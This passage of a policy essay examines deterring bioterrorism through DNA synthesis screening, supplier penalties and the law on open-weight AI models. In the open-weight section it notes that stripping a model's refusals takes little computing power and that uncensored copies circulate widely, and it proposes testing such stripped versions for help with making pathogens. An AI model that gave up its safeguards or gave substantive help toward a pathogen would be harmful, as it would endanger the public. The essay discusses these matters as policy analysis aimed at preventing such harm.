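A misanthrope who counts every death as a gain would still prefer attacking to doing nothing if vaccines and respirators reduced the toll he expected from ten million to 100,000. Resilience would not deter him, but it would save 9.9 million lives if he attacked. He may also look for a germ that the defences do not cover, which is a reason to favour measures such as clean air that work against many germs.

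Resilience protects the public against natural diseases whether or not it deters anyone. Gronvall wants more money for vaccines and hospitals partly for this reason, and regards DNA screening as only one of many tools.

### Punishing careless suppliers

A fine can deter a company that sells DNA even when the buyer expects to die and fears no punishment. The company can be found at its address, and it could lose its customers and its licence to trade. It makes little profit on a suspicious order, so a modest penalty can outweigh the gain. In the condition for deterrence, *a* and L are therefore large for the company, and G is ordinary.

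| Supplier | What it can lose | What a government can require |
|---|---|---|
| Synthesis firm | Sales, fines, approved status | Check orders and customers, and report suspicions |
| Laboratory | Research money, permits | Secure its samples and report losses quickly |
| AI developer | Fines, damages, access to markets | Test models before releasing them |
| Hosting site | Legal protection, paying customers | Act on reports of illegal material |
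| Government | Trade, aid, reputation | Regulate the suppliers on its territory |

The penalty still has to be large enough to deter. A Senate bill by Tom Cotton, a Republican, and Amy Klobuchar, a Democrat, would allow fines of up to $500,000 for individuals and $750,000 for companies (PolicyRisk, *Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act of 2026*, 2026). A company that saved $200,000 a year by not screening would lose money on average under the maximum fine if its chance of being caught exceeded about 27 percent a year. The June version of California's bill capped the fine at $1,000 (California Senate Committee on Health, *Gene synthesis equipment manufacturers and providers*, 2026), which a firm could earn back from one good order.

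Losing federal research money is a much heavier penalty for a university. Under the November policy, one researcher's violation can count against the whole institution, which gives the university a strong reason to supervise its staff but also gives the staff a reason to hide mistakes. A better rule would punish laboratories for lax security or late reporting and be lenient with those that promptly report a theft.

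Suing suppliers after an attack would deter them less than regular inspections would. A pandemic might do a trillion dollars of damage, but a company worth $1 billion can pay only a thousandth of that. The company therefore has too little reason to guard against the worst outcomes, which economists call the judgment-proof problem. Governments can partly solve it by requiring insurance, or by fining companies for poor precautions before any harm occurs.

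### The law on open-weight models

As of late 2026, neither American federal law nor European Union law requires developers to get a licence before publishing a model's weights. Private licences do set conditions, such as the ban on weapons development in Meta's terms for its Llama models, but anyone planning mass murder has already accepted far worse penalties than a claim for breach of licence.

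The EU's AI Act comes closest to regulating releases. It excuses open-weight models from some paperwork unless they pose "systemic risk", a category that includes most models trained with more than 10²⁵ computing operations. Developers of systemic-risk models must assess and reduce serious risks and report serious incidents. Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to fine developers up to 3 percent of their worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission's guidelines generally treat someone who modifies a model as a new developer only if the modification uses more than a third of the computing power used to train the original. Removing a model's refusals takes far less, so people who publish uncensored copies usually escape these duties.

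California's law on frontier AI, in force since January 2026, requires the largest developers to publish their plans for managing catastrophic risks and report critical safety incidents. Developers can face penalties of up to $1 million per violation, but they do not need permission to release a model.

Victims of a mass-casualty attack might also sue the developer of an open-weight model used in it. An American court would ask whether the developer took reasonable care and whether its carelessness caused the harm. Courts often decide that another person's deliberate crime breaks the chain of causation unless the crime was foreseeable. A developer's own tests could show that it was foreseeable, so liability alone may discourage testing. No court appears to have decided such a case.

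EU countries have until 9 December 2026 to adopt a directive that treats software, including AI, as a product whose maker can be liable for defects even if it wasn't careless. The directive excludes free and open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity. A company that gives away a model's weights to attract paying customers might not qualify.

Sites that host models face less legal risk. American law generally shields websites from civil claims over what their users upload, though not from federal criminal law. European law protects a host until it learns of illegal content and fails to act. Uncensored models are not in themselves illegal in most places, so these rules give sites little reason to remove the thousands of copies they host.

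Sherwood-Randall and colleagues want Congress to require safety tests before release and monitoring for misuse afterwards, at least for models above set levels of computing power and biological ability. They would reward companies for independent audits and thorough testing, for instance with tax credits or some protection from lawsuits. But the developer of an open model cannot monitor copies that others run privately. A government could forbid open releases, exempt them, or require more before release to make up for the lack of monitoring.

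The last option seems best for most models. Developers would leave hazardous biological research out of the training data and test a version of the model with its refusals removed, since attackers will use such a version. If that version still gave substantial help with making a pathogen, the developer would have to keep the weights private.

### Objections to controlling the means

These measures cost money. Screening also slows research, and better ventilation alone would mean altering millions of buildings. But the same measures would help in natural pandemics. The International Monetary Fund estimated that COVID-19 cost the world about $13.8 trillion in lost output through 2024. In another pandemic on that scale, a $500 billion programme would pay for itself if it prevented 4 percent of the loss.

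Checking customers and keeping records for eight years also extends surveillance, and officials may later want the records for other purposes. DNA screening affects few people, though, because few buy synthetic genes. The Cotton–Klobuchar bill would support ways to detect a dangerous order split between several companies while protecting customers' privacy. Monitoring conversations with AI models is more intrusive, because millions of people use them for private matters. Clean air and vaccine research don't require keeping records on individuals.

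Rules can also concentrate power. Large companies can afford compliance staff, and controls on open models would leave a few firms deciding who may use the most capable systems. Hopkins (2026), in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, warns of regulatory capture, in which an industry comes to control its regulator. The AI executives who signed the June letter endorsed a rule whose costs fall mainly on DNA companies, although DNA companies signed it too. A regulator can limit favouritism by basing duties on a model's measured danger, exempting weaker models, and guaranteeing outside researchers access to closed ones.

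Scientists worry that controls will weaken the research that defends against disease. In July 2026 the American government stopped funding "dangerous gain-of-function research", meaning certain work that could make germs more harmful. The epidemiologist Marc Lipsitch, who has long favoured stricter controls, said the vague policy might be anywhere from "too permissive to too restrictive", according to SEJ's *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews*. Gronvall thought the policy was meant to discourage infectious-disease research generally. Their criticism is a good reason to write narrow rules. It applies less to DNA screening, which lets a legitimate laboratory buy even a dangerous sequence once the supplier has checked the buyer. One of Monrad and colleagues' goals is cheap, easy access for such customers.

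The hardest objection to answer is that foreign suppliers can ignore all these rules. ChinaTalk reports that about 34 percent of the world's DNA synthesis providers are in China, and an attacker could order from whichever country checks least. Hopkins thinks access to the American market could be enough to get many foreign suppliers to screen without a treaty. ChinaTalk recommends that the United States and China discuss screening in their AI talks, since it would burden neither much and neither has a strong reason to oppose it.

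Market access gives governments less leverage over AI models, because a foreign developer can publish a model's weights for free and anyone can copy them. An American ban on releasing a model would achieve little if an equally capable Chinese model were already public. An attacker using that model would still need DNA, equipment and somewhere to work, and the pathogen would still have to spread through buildings where the owners could clean the air.
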